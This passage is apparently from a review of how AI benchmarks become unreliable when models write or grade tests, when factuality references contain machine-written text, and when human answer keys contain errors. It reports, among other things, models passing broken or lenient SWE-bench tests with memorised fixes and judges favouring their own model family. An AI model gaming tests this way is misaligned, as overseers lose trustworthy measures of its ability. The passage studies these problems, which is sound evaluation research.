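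ConStat's result is weaker confirmation than it seems. The method predicts a model's score on the human-made benchmark from scores on generated ones and treats an unexpectedly high score as a sign of contamination, so it relies on the same gap it is supposed to explain. Contamination is plausible, since MATH had been public since 2021, but a model could also just be worse at the kind of question that models write.

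If some models had seen the human-made test before, that would distort the self-bias figures for individual models but not the average. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on that test must average exactly 1. The average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group average on the tests they wrote.

### Sharing the work among several models

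*SILENCER* proposes a remedy of the same name, in which several models work together to write tests. They pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each model also receives the others' answers before finalizing its answer key. The program then combines the models' tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the combined result. The table shows the effect in mathematics, along with the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests.

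| | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics, wording and answers | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Same, with the authors' tests combined | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more computing than a single author would.

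Most of the fall in self-bias came from combining the tests, which reduces each author's advantage because each writes only some of the questions. The answer keys barely improved, with o3-mini judging 87.7% of the answers correct before the models consulted each other and 89.2% afterwards.

Self-bias can therefore be near zero even when the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the items. If all the models that write the tests make the same mistake, it raises all their scores together, so comparing them with one another does not reveal it. The weighting cannot correct this because it favours tests that agree with the majority. The correlation with human-made tests is somewhat reassuring, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that several models have been exposed to those benchmarks.

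### Writing the test and grading it

When a test has no answer key, a model may both write the questions and judge the answers. A judge may favour its own output because the style is predictable to it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the advantage a model gains by judging its own answers from the advantage it gains by writing the test.

The experiments used translation into English from four languages with little online text: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language, and all three translated every passage. In one arrangement, MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations, graded the translations, so a model could gain an advantage only from having written the passages. In another, the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations. In a third, models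 graded translations of human-written passages.

Xu and colleagues ranked the three translators on each passage, with 1 as the best rank. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means it ranks better on its own test.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the passages | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
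| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Writing the test improved a model's rank by an average of 0.15 places across the three models, grading it by 0.35 and doing both by 0.37. Each model ranked first on the test it both wrote and graded.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the advantages a model gains from writing a test and from grading it compound. The table supports this only in part. All three models gained a larger advantage from doing both than from writing alone, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more when they graded translations of human-written passages than when they graded translations of passages they had written. The human-written passages were different texts, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing that row directly with the others. Still, the figures suggest that replacing the grader would remove more of the bias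 than replacing the test's author.

These numbers also aren't based on a human ranking. Self-bias here is the difference between a model's judgments and those of its two rivals, which have biases of their own. The result for writing alone is more reliable because it relies on MetricX-QE, which is not one of the three models being compared.

A model could have an advantage on passages it wrote because it handles its own writing habits better. All three models wrote less varied Aymara and Bemba than people do, and 22% of Gemini's passages got stuck repeating the same phrase. When Gemini translated these passages, it was slightly more likely than the other models to drop the repetition. Xu and colleagues then picked the 50 most varied and the 50 most repetitive passages from each set of 200. All three models had a smaller advantage on the varied passages, and Claude had none.

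The bias was also much smaller, at no more than 0.15 of a rank, when the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba. In a second experiment, with open-ended chatbot questions, Gemini's self-bias went from −0.02 in English to −0.39 in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both. Writing in a language the models know well seems to reduce the bias, though not every time.

### Rewritten questions and leaked answers

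Benchmark builders often look for contamination by checking whether a model does worse on questions published after its training data ended. *InteractBench* (2026), which presents a set of programming problems, ran this kind of check on six models and found no sudden drop.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff date depended on whether a model had written the questions. Eight models answered 1,643 questions that o4-mini had written from research papers, and their accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoff dates. The researchers then blanked out important words in the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier study, three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

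One explanation is that the models had seen the older papers in training but could use that memory only when the question kept the original wording. However, the two tests are hard to compare because deriving a result in five steps is a different task from recalling a missing word. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that recent papers may contain easier theorems. That could explain why accuracy rose, and it could have hidden a drop.

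A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events and had o4-mini reword them while keeping the options and correct answers. The table shows how accuracy changed after each model's cutoff, in percentage points.

| | Original wording | Reworded by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
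| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

In all three models, rewording reduced the drop that served as a warning sign, but most of GPT-4o mini's drop remained. Rewording LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, removed the clear drop that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown.

Zhang and colleagues also examined OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using 40 papers from that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions but only seven of the 40 model-written questions.

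Rewriting questions may be useful if it stops a model from benefiting from memorised text. But a model can also learn a theorem from a paper and apply it to a reworded question, and a check by date may then miss the advantage. Zhang and colleagues stress that the absence of a drop does not prove the absence of contamination, so a benchmark builder who has a model rewrite leaked questions can't take a flat curve as evidence that the contamination is gone.

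On the physics test, o4-mini wrote the questions, graded the answers and got the highest score. Its first place is difficult to interpret because writing and grading the test may have given it an advantage. Any such advantage would apply both before and after its cutoff date, so it hardly affects the comparison by date.

### When the ranking holds

Model-written tests can rank systems correctly when the systems differ widely in ability and none of them wrote the test. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude write and grade tests for three weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B. In Bemba, where each test-writing model had ranked itself first, all three ranked the weaker models in the same order. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemma also came first on the tests by GPT-4.1 and Claude, so its position did not depend on Gemini.

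Agreement between test authors is weaker evidence when it concerns close competitors, because the authors may share a preference. Agreement can also fall when details of the set-up change. Gupta and colleagues ranked Claude models by how often they favoured an option connected with themselves, then varied the settings and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in almost every version, but the order of the others changed.

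Whether a test finds a behaviour can depend on which model writes the test. One of the quirks makes a model steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The altered and unaltered models differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did.

Anthropic tried to even out such effects in Petri by using each of five models as both auditor and judge. Each of the 14 models tested had 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores, averaged over all 25 auditor-judge pairings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, and four of the five judges came from Anthropic or OpenAI. This effect is probably too small to explain large differences, but averaging over these judges would not cancel it for Grok 4 or Kimi K2, because no judge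 came from either model's family.

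## Checking facts against references that AI helped to write

A model's biography of a chemist may contain thirty statements that the test's designers did not foresee, so there is no answer key for them. Factuality scoring instead checks them against an existing text, usually Wikipedia or web search results. If a model wrote part of that text, the biography is being checked partly against AI-generated writing.

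### From a text to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method. The evaluator asks a model to write a biography of someone who has a Wikipedia page. Another model splits the biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and a search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each statement. A judge model then decides whether the passages support the statement. Each biography's score is the percentage of its statements that are supported, and the model's score is the average over all the biographies.

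Human checkers first gave ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, a search engine combined with a language model, 71%. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers automated it. For each of the three systems they studied, at least one automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

The score counts a statement as correct if Wikipedia, the reference source, supports it, even if the statement is false. The method assumes that the source does not contradict itself, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source remake, keeps this assumption.

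Min and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge the statements with and without Wikipedia. The table shows the share it accepted.

| Author of the biographies | Human checkers | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 90.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 74.8% |

Judging from memory, ChatGPT ranked PerplexityAI last instead of first. The judge probably made many of the same factual errors as InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which also come from OpenAI. A general tendency to answer "true" would not explain why PerplexityAI's score rose so little. The Wikipedia passages corrected most of the problem because they contained information the judge lacked. Passages that repeated the judge's mistakes could not have corrected it.

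SAFE, the other founding method, also has a model split the text into statements, but checks each one by searching the web, according to *EAVer* (2026). Researchers still use material from both methods. The main test set in *ElementCheck* (2026) has 400 prompts, of which 80 come from FActScore's biographies and 80 from LongFact, the question set published with SAFE. OpenAI used the same two sources in 2025 to test how often GPT-5 made false claims with web browsing on. It reported a rate of 0.7–1.0% for the "thinking" version and 4.5–5.7% for the older model o3.

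Newer checkers search more thoroughly. *DeepFact* (2026) presents one that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the paper's own benchmark. The benchmark's developers publish a reason for each label and revise the labels as stronger checkers appear. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but the checker's advantage over SAFE is hard to interpret because the labels were developed alongside it.

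The date of the reference matters too. Min and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, so their human labels use Wikipedia as it stood no more than six months after ChatGPT's release. A checker that searches the live web can also use newer pages, so the same answer may score differently a year later. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which presents a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims, ties every label to the date the researchers retrieved the evidence. It also limits evidence to approved websites but not to particular pages, so a machine-written page on an approved site would still count.

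### How a false claim gains support

A wrong birth year can reach a checker through the web as well as through Wikipedia. Suppose a chemist was born in 1934, but a model writes 1931 and a small museum publishes the text on its website. An evaluator later tests model A, which is related to the first model and also writes 1931, and model B, which writes 1934. If the checker retrieves the museum's page, it accepts A's year and rejects B's. If each biography has 30 statements and the other 29 are correct, A scores 100% and B scores 97%, when the scores should be reversed.

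The error can stop if someone at the museum notices it or if the checker retrieves an obituary with the right year. If the checker retrieves both the erroneous page and the obituary, the judge has to choose between them. FActScore assumes a consistent source, so it doesn't cover this case.

Min and colleagues found an example of a wrong reference when they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements. PerplexityAI had written that a film brought its director "various" awards for a debut. Wikipedia contained the same false sentence, citing a news article that did not support it, but a table on Wikipedia correctly listed a single award. The human checkers rejected the statement, but an automatic checker that retrieved only the sentence would have accepted it. A person could have written that sentence without a language model, and PerplexityAI probably got the error from Wikipedia. Because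 developers train models on Wikipedia, models could share its errors even before anyone used a model to edit it.

True statements can also fail. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This is on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper but not on its page about Arbore, and the checkers marked it as unsupported. The checkers were wrong about three of the 30 statements, typically in this way. Another seven failed only after the checkers had read a whole page, often because the page did not mention the fact. Some of those seven may be true, since an encyclopedia omits many facts.

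An evaluator can avoid recent AI text by using an old copy of Wikipedia, but will then mark true statements about recent events as wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages in test sets also make models more likely to give obsolete answers.

Errors in the reference matter more as models improve. Suppose models A and B each make 1,000 claims, of which ten are false. Five of A's false claims also appear on web pages, and B gets those five facts right. If the checker relies on those pages every time, it accepts A's five false claims and rejects five of B's true ones. The measured error rates are then 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B, although both true rates are 1%. If both models were wrong 40% of the time, the same five errors would shift the measured rates only to 39.5% and 40.5%.

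### Simulated contamination

In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran two simulations, one on translation and one on question answering, to find out what would happen if models rewrote reference texts on a large scale.

The translation test used Flores, a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences with reference translations in many languages. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini translate the English originals into 11 languages to create a second set of references, then scored three translation systems against both sets. Their measures included BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with the reference, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words' meanings. The table shows the results for French.

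| System | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, GPT reference | BERTScore, original reference | BERTScore, GPT reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Facebook) | 87.04 | 96.75 | 0.910 | 0.937 |
| Helsinki-NLP | 88.39 | 89.40 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| mT5 (Google) | 68.33 | 65.93 | 0.867 | 0.887 |

NLLB overtakes Helsinki-NLP on BLEU but not on BERTScore, where both gain the same amount, so the reversal depends on the measure. The general rise in scores is better supported, because both systems had higher BERTScores against the GPT references in all 11 languages. The exact BLEU figures may be unreliable, since the paper gives two different pairs of scores for mT5's German translations.

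The simulation replaced every reference, which is far more than has happened to Wikipedia. If BLEU changed in proportion to the share replaced, NLLB would overtake Helsinki-NLP in French once about 16% of the references came from GPT-4o-mini. BLEU does not change exactly in proportion, but the calculation suggests that close rankings could change well before a model had written all the references. The higher scores could also arise without shared errors, because a sentence can have many good translations and translation systems may choose wordings similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

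The second simulation used Wikinews, a news site run by the same foundation as Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions about articles from 2020 to 2024. The researchers also gave copies of the articles to a model with the instruction "Revise the following news". Models then answered the questions with either the three most similar passages or the whole article to read. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the 1,857 questions it wrote, across all five years. With nothing to read, it answered 74.9% correctly.

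| Version of the articles | Three retrieved passages | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84.5% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's revisions did almost no harm, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's removed information needed to answer the questions. In one article, President Macron of France had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revised version merged his statement with the British position, and the answering model chose the United Kingdom instead of France. A factuality checker that used such a text might reject a true statement about Macron.

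The newer Gemini model lost less information than the old one, so this particular problem may shrink. The experiment also probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers accepted every revision, whereas Wikipedia's editors choose which passages to change and can restore a lost detail. The researchers acknowledge that their simulations may miss how people and models edit together. On the other hand, models are more likely to invent facts when they write articles from memory than when they revise correct ones, and the experiment did not test writing from memory.

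In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added whole new pages instead. For each of 1,000 search queries, they collected ten real web pages, then added 20 that GPT-5 Nano had written from the real ones in the style of a search-marketing specialist. The new pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results, for both a keyword-based program and one that used a language model. The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68% and 71%, so an evaluator who watched only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence had come from one model.

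When the researchers added pages with deliberately false names and numbers, the keyword program ranked some of them in the top ten, where they made up 19% of results at the end. The language model ranked almost none there. However, a model may reject a planted falsehood because it conflicts with what the model has learned. Its own mistakes would not conflict with that, so it might not reject them. The false pages, unlike the others, were also generated without any real pages as input, which may have made them easier to reject.

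### Whether search systems prefer machine-written text

The pages in that experiment contained keywords chosen to raise their search ranking. Other researchers have asked whether search programs favour machine-written text even without such keywords. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering this preference, called source bias, in 2024. In the standard test, a language model rewrites each passage without changing its meaning, and researchers put both versions in one collection to see which ranks higher.

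Later work confirms the preference for machine-written text in some search programs but not in others. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced it with four programs and noted that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. They compared versions of the program Contriever with and without that training on 7,830 questions. Without the training, the human-written version of the right passage ranked first for 23.5% of questions and the machine-written version for 19.6%. With the training, the figures were 25.9% and 32.5%.

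*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search programs on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels all favored machine-written text on every dataset, although not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight showed no consistent preference. The five programs' preference was often slight. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, four of them gave machine-written passages about 51 or 52% of the weight in the top five results, where 50% would be neutral, and the fifth gave them 60%.

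Both studies therefore trace the bias to training. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that passages labelled as relevant, like machine-written ones, tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than other passages, so a program may learn to treat these features as signs of relevance. But predictability alone explains little. The correlation between perplexity, which is lower for predictable text, and the programs' ranking scores was only about −0.03 to −0.02, and Xion and Nejdl also found little support for predictability as an explanation.

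*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search does not consistently rank either human-written or machine-written documents higher, but that it tends to favour machine-written ones when a model has rephrased the query. This could affect automatic fact-checkers, since a model often writes their search queries.

A model may also prefer its own text when it retrieves it. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) turned a model's answers into articles and gave them back to the model along with ordinary web pages. The model cited its own articles more often than the web pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality. They left out questions with a single correct answer, so the result may not apply to checking facts such as birth years.

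Source bias can make a reference less accurate when the machine-written page contains an error that the human-written page does not. It has no such effect in these tests, because both versions of a passage say the same thing.

### How much of this reaches a real benchmark

The problem is smaller where most reference text is old, written by people or corrected by editors, as is largely true of Wikipedia as a whole. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates from word frequencies that language models had affected only about 1% of the text in some categories by early 2025. Some tests avoid the problem by fixing their answers in advance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* measures false answers with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions whose answer key does not change when new web pages appear.

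The reply is weaker for obscure subjects, because fewer editors watch their articles. Models also make more unsupported claims about these subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the least-known.

The reference's independence is weaker still when checkers search the web. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Druck and Smith also found that a substantial share of the references cited by models were AI-generated, but they used a different detector, counted mixed texts as AI-generated and asked mostly for comparisons of products or places, which attract marketing pages. Neither study checked whether the pages were accurate, and a fact-checker searching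 for one specific claim may find a different mix.

None of these studies measures how much machine-written references have shifted the scores of a factuality benchmark in use. Researchers could measure this by scoring the same answers against an old and a current copy of the reference. They would then have to examine each changed verdict by hand, because many would result from ordinary updates or human corrections to the reference.

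## Audits that found errors in human-made benchmarks

Answer keys contained many errors before models began writing them. Auditors have since found mistakes in several of the benchmarks that AI companies use to compare their best systems, including some that experts wrote and reviewed. Many auditors now use models to choose which answers to recheck. This helps them find errors but can make a human-made key less independent of the models it is used to test.

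### Exam questions with wrong answers

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions, many of them taken from practice exams. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 random questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. They looked up the original source where they could. They found errors in more than 9% of these questions. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%, because the sample took the same number of questions from each subject even though subjects differ in size.

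In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error, and in 33 of them the answer key was wrong. Many of these questions are easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the benchmark's makers extracted the questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, the second part of some multi-line questions became option A.

The ten models in the comparison scored 55–60% in virology, and 86–93% after the researchers dropped the faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B also rose from 16th place to first, but the change in rank is much less clear than the change in scores, because only 43 questions remained and a single answer separated first place from fifth.

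Models usually matched the answer key less often on the faulty questions than on the others, but in professional law and formal logic they matched it about as often or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these questions in training. If so, contamination led the models to repeat human mistakes in the key, so the key was no longer independent of the models even though no model had written any of it. Another possible explanation is that the models guessed the intended answers to unclear questions, which the researchers also counted as faulty.

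The researchers, most of them at universities, did this review without models, then tested whether models could have done it. Claude 3 Opus found 84% of the errors when it could consult retrieved passages, but most of the questions it flagged had no errors. By 2026, models were good enough for auditors to use them for a first pass.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI collected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. The organisers tested submitted questions on several leading models and generally sent a question to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

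Keeping only the questions that models fail produces the hard test the organisers wanted, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. The models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and match the wrong key on 10% of the others. Screening then keeps 190 sound questions and 45 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 19%. If better models answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 sound questions would remain, and nearly half of the test would have wrong keys. Human reviewers can remove some of these errors afterwards, but they have to find them among questions that few people can answer.

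*HLE-Verified* (2026), which presents a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, cites a July 2025 estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The estimate comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists and so has an interest in how such tools are tested. The corrected version still contains disputed questions, which its makers hope other researchers will help resolve.

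*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. Selection did not depend on whether a model agreed with the answer key, so 16% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for questions of this kind, though not for the whole exam.

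Screening removes questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the key, but keeps questions where the key is wrong and the models answer differently. In the example with 235 surviving questions, a perfect solver would score only 81%. These remaining errors make good models look worse than they are, but give no special advantage to the models used for screening.

### Software tests that reject correct programs

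In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source program. Automated tests that programmers wrote for the original fix check the result, so they serve as the answer key. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any that an engineer flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

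The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems. A problem with an overly lenient test, for example, would never have entered the audit, because the test would accept o3's faulty program every time.

People judged the tests, but a separate check for contamination relied mostly on models. GPT-5 prompted three other models for what they had memorized about each problem, and a model judge rated how much their answers revealed. People then reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Memorization is especially useful when a test is faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix may produce the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2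 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned release notes that described a detail missing from the problem.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits if their remaining failures turn out to be caused by errors in the benchmark. But the audit also reflected badly on the company, which had made SWE-bench Verified and had missed many errors in its earlier review. OpenAI published examples in enough detail for other programmers to check them.

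In February 2026 OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

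Models had a larger role in this audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI asked the engineers to form an opinion before they read the models' analysis, which should have reduced anchoring.

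The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that are too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher did so in 4.1%. This fault matters for independence because a model's wrong answer can pass a lenient test.

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It does not report checking any of the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

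A model can pass a broken task. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain much of this. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the instructions left out.

### Mathematics problems with small mistakes

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and other experts reviewed each problem. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

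Later checks found far more errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) lists the corrected set as the result of that review, which ended in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. That is about 30 more than a third of the problems, so the later work probably found errors that the AI-assisted review had missed.

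The gap between 5% and 42% is hard to explain by chance. The benchmark changed after 2024, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors, but the first reviewers also likely overlooked a lot. Solving such a problem from scratch can take days, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead may repeat the author's mistake. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and tired readers tend to miss such errors.

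The corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same. This fits the view that people's scattered mistakes affect all systems about equally, though such mistakes can still hide how capable the systems are. If all 147 errors had made the answer key wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers, so the model may have been closer to the maximum possible score than its result suggested.

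OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch withheld some. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the withheld ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the withheld ones. These results do not suggest that access gave it a consistent advantage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version when Epoch released it, so the correction did not put OpenAI in first place either.

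### Repairing only the disputed answers

A model can help people correct a benchmark's answer key, but the result depends on which items they check. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the maintainers review only the items where a model's answer differs from the key. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 items, the maintainers fix the other 40 errors but miss those 20.

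The key is now 98% accurate, up from 94%, but 20 of its answers are still wrong. A perfect solver therefore scores only 98%, while a model that repeats those 20 errors and gets everything else right scores 100%. Since that model never disagrees with the key, the maintainers have no more disagreements to review, and the benchmark appears to be solved and free of errors.

This kind of repair can also give different scores to two equally accurate models. Suppose a second model also makes 20 mistakes, but they match a different 20 of the key's original errors.

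| | True accuracy | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Model used for the repair | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Rival model | 98% | 96% | 96% |

The rival gains 20 correct answers that the old key rejected, but it loses credit for its own 20 mistakes, which the maintainers have now fixed in the key. The model used for the repair keeps the credit for all of its mistakes. Every correction was right, but together they gave the repair model a four-point lead over an equally good rival.

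OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. If it had instead removed only the faulty problems that o3 failed, the benchmark would have kept any faulty tests that o3 happened to pass.

Maintainers can address this by reviewing a random sample of the undisputed items as well as the disputed ones. In the example, the model and the key agree on 960 items, of which 20 are wrong. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about two errors, although about one such sample in nine would contain none. The maintainers would not find all the remaining errors this way, but they could estimate how many there are and decide whether to check more. The reviewers should work without seeing the model's answers, which could influence their judgment.

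### An audit that included random items

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, reviewed both random and suspect items from BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns a question into a database query. The evaluator runs the system's query and a human-written reference query and compares the results. One question asks for the account numbers of certain bank clients. Several accounts qualify, but the reference query returns only one, so a system that correctly returns all of them loses the point.

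The researchers randomly sampled 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set. Two doctoral students independently judged each reference query, and two professors settled their disagreements. The researchers found errors in 68 of the 200 tasks (34%). They also confirmed 109 errors among tasks whose queries BIRD's maintainers had later changed. Eleven of these were already in the random sample, so the two sets together contain 298 tasks and 166 errors.

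The random sample showed that the maintainers' own review had missed 47 of the 68 errors. In that review, a team that included five doctoral students used a year of user feedback to update the benchmark in November 2025.

It also showed how many errors an audit based on disagreement would miss. Zhou and colleagues had four models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write their own queries. The table compares three ways of using those queries to flag errors in the 200 tasks. SALUS, the researchers' program, combines the models' results with other clues and learns which model to trust for each kind of query.

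| Method | Errors found (of 68) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 51 | 15 |
| Majority of the four models | 60 | 25 |
| SALUS | 62 | 15 |

If maintainers had reviewed only the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 disputed, they would have missed 17 errors in the 200 tasks. For most of these, the model's query presumably gave the same result as the benchmark's faulty query. Some of the errors may be harmless, because a faulty query can still return the right result from a particular database. A majority vote among several models would have missed eight errors, but the researchers could measure this improvement only because people had also checked the tasks that no model disputed.

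The researchers also used the random sample to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark. SALUS flagged 37.2% of the tasks in the November 2025 version, and the estimate after the Rogan–Gladen correction was about 37% (95% range 30–43%). The correction requires SALUS's sensitivity, the share of faulty tasks it flags, which cannot be estimated from an audit of flagged tasks alone.

Zhou and colleagues have an incentive to find many errors, since they are presenting a tool that detects them. Other audits of BIRD's development set have reported error rates from 7% to 50%, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as an error. Even the two students agreed on only 86% of the 298 tasks they labelled. Still, many of the errors, such as a hint that names the wrong racing driver, would be hard to defend under any definition.

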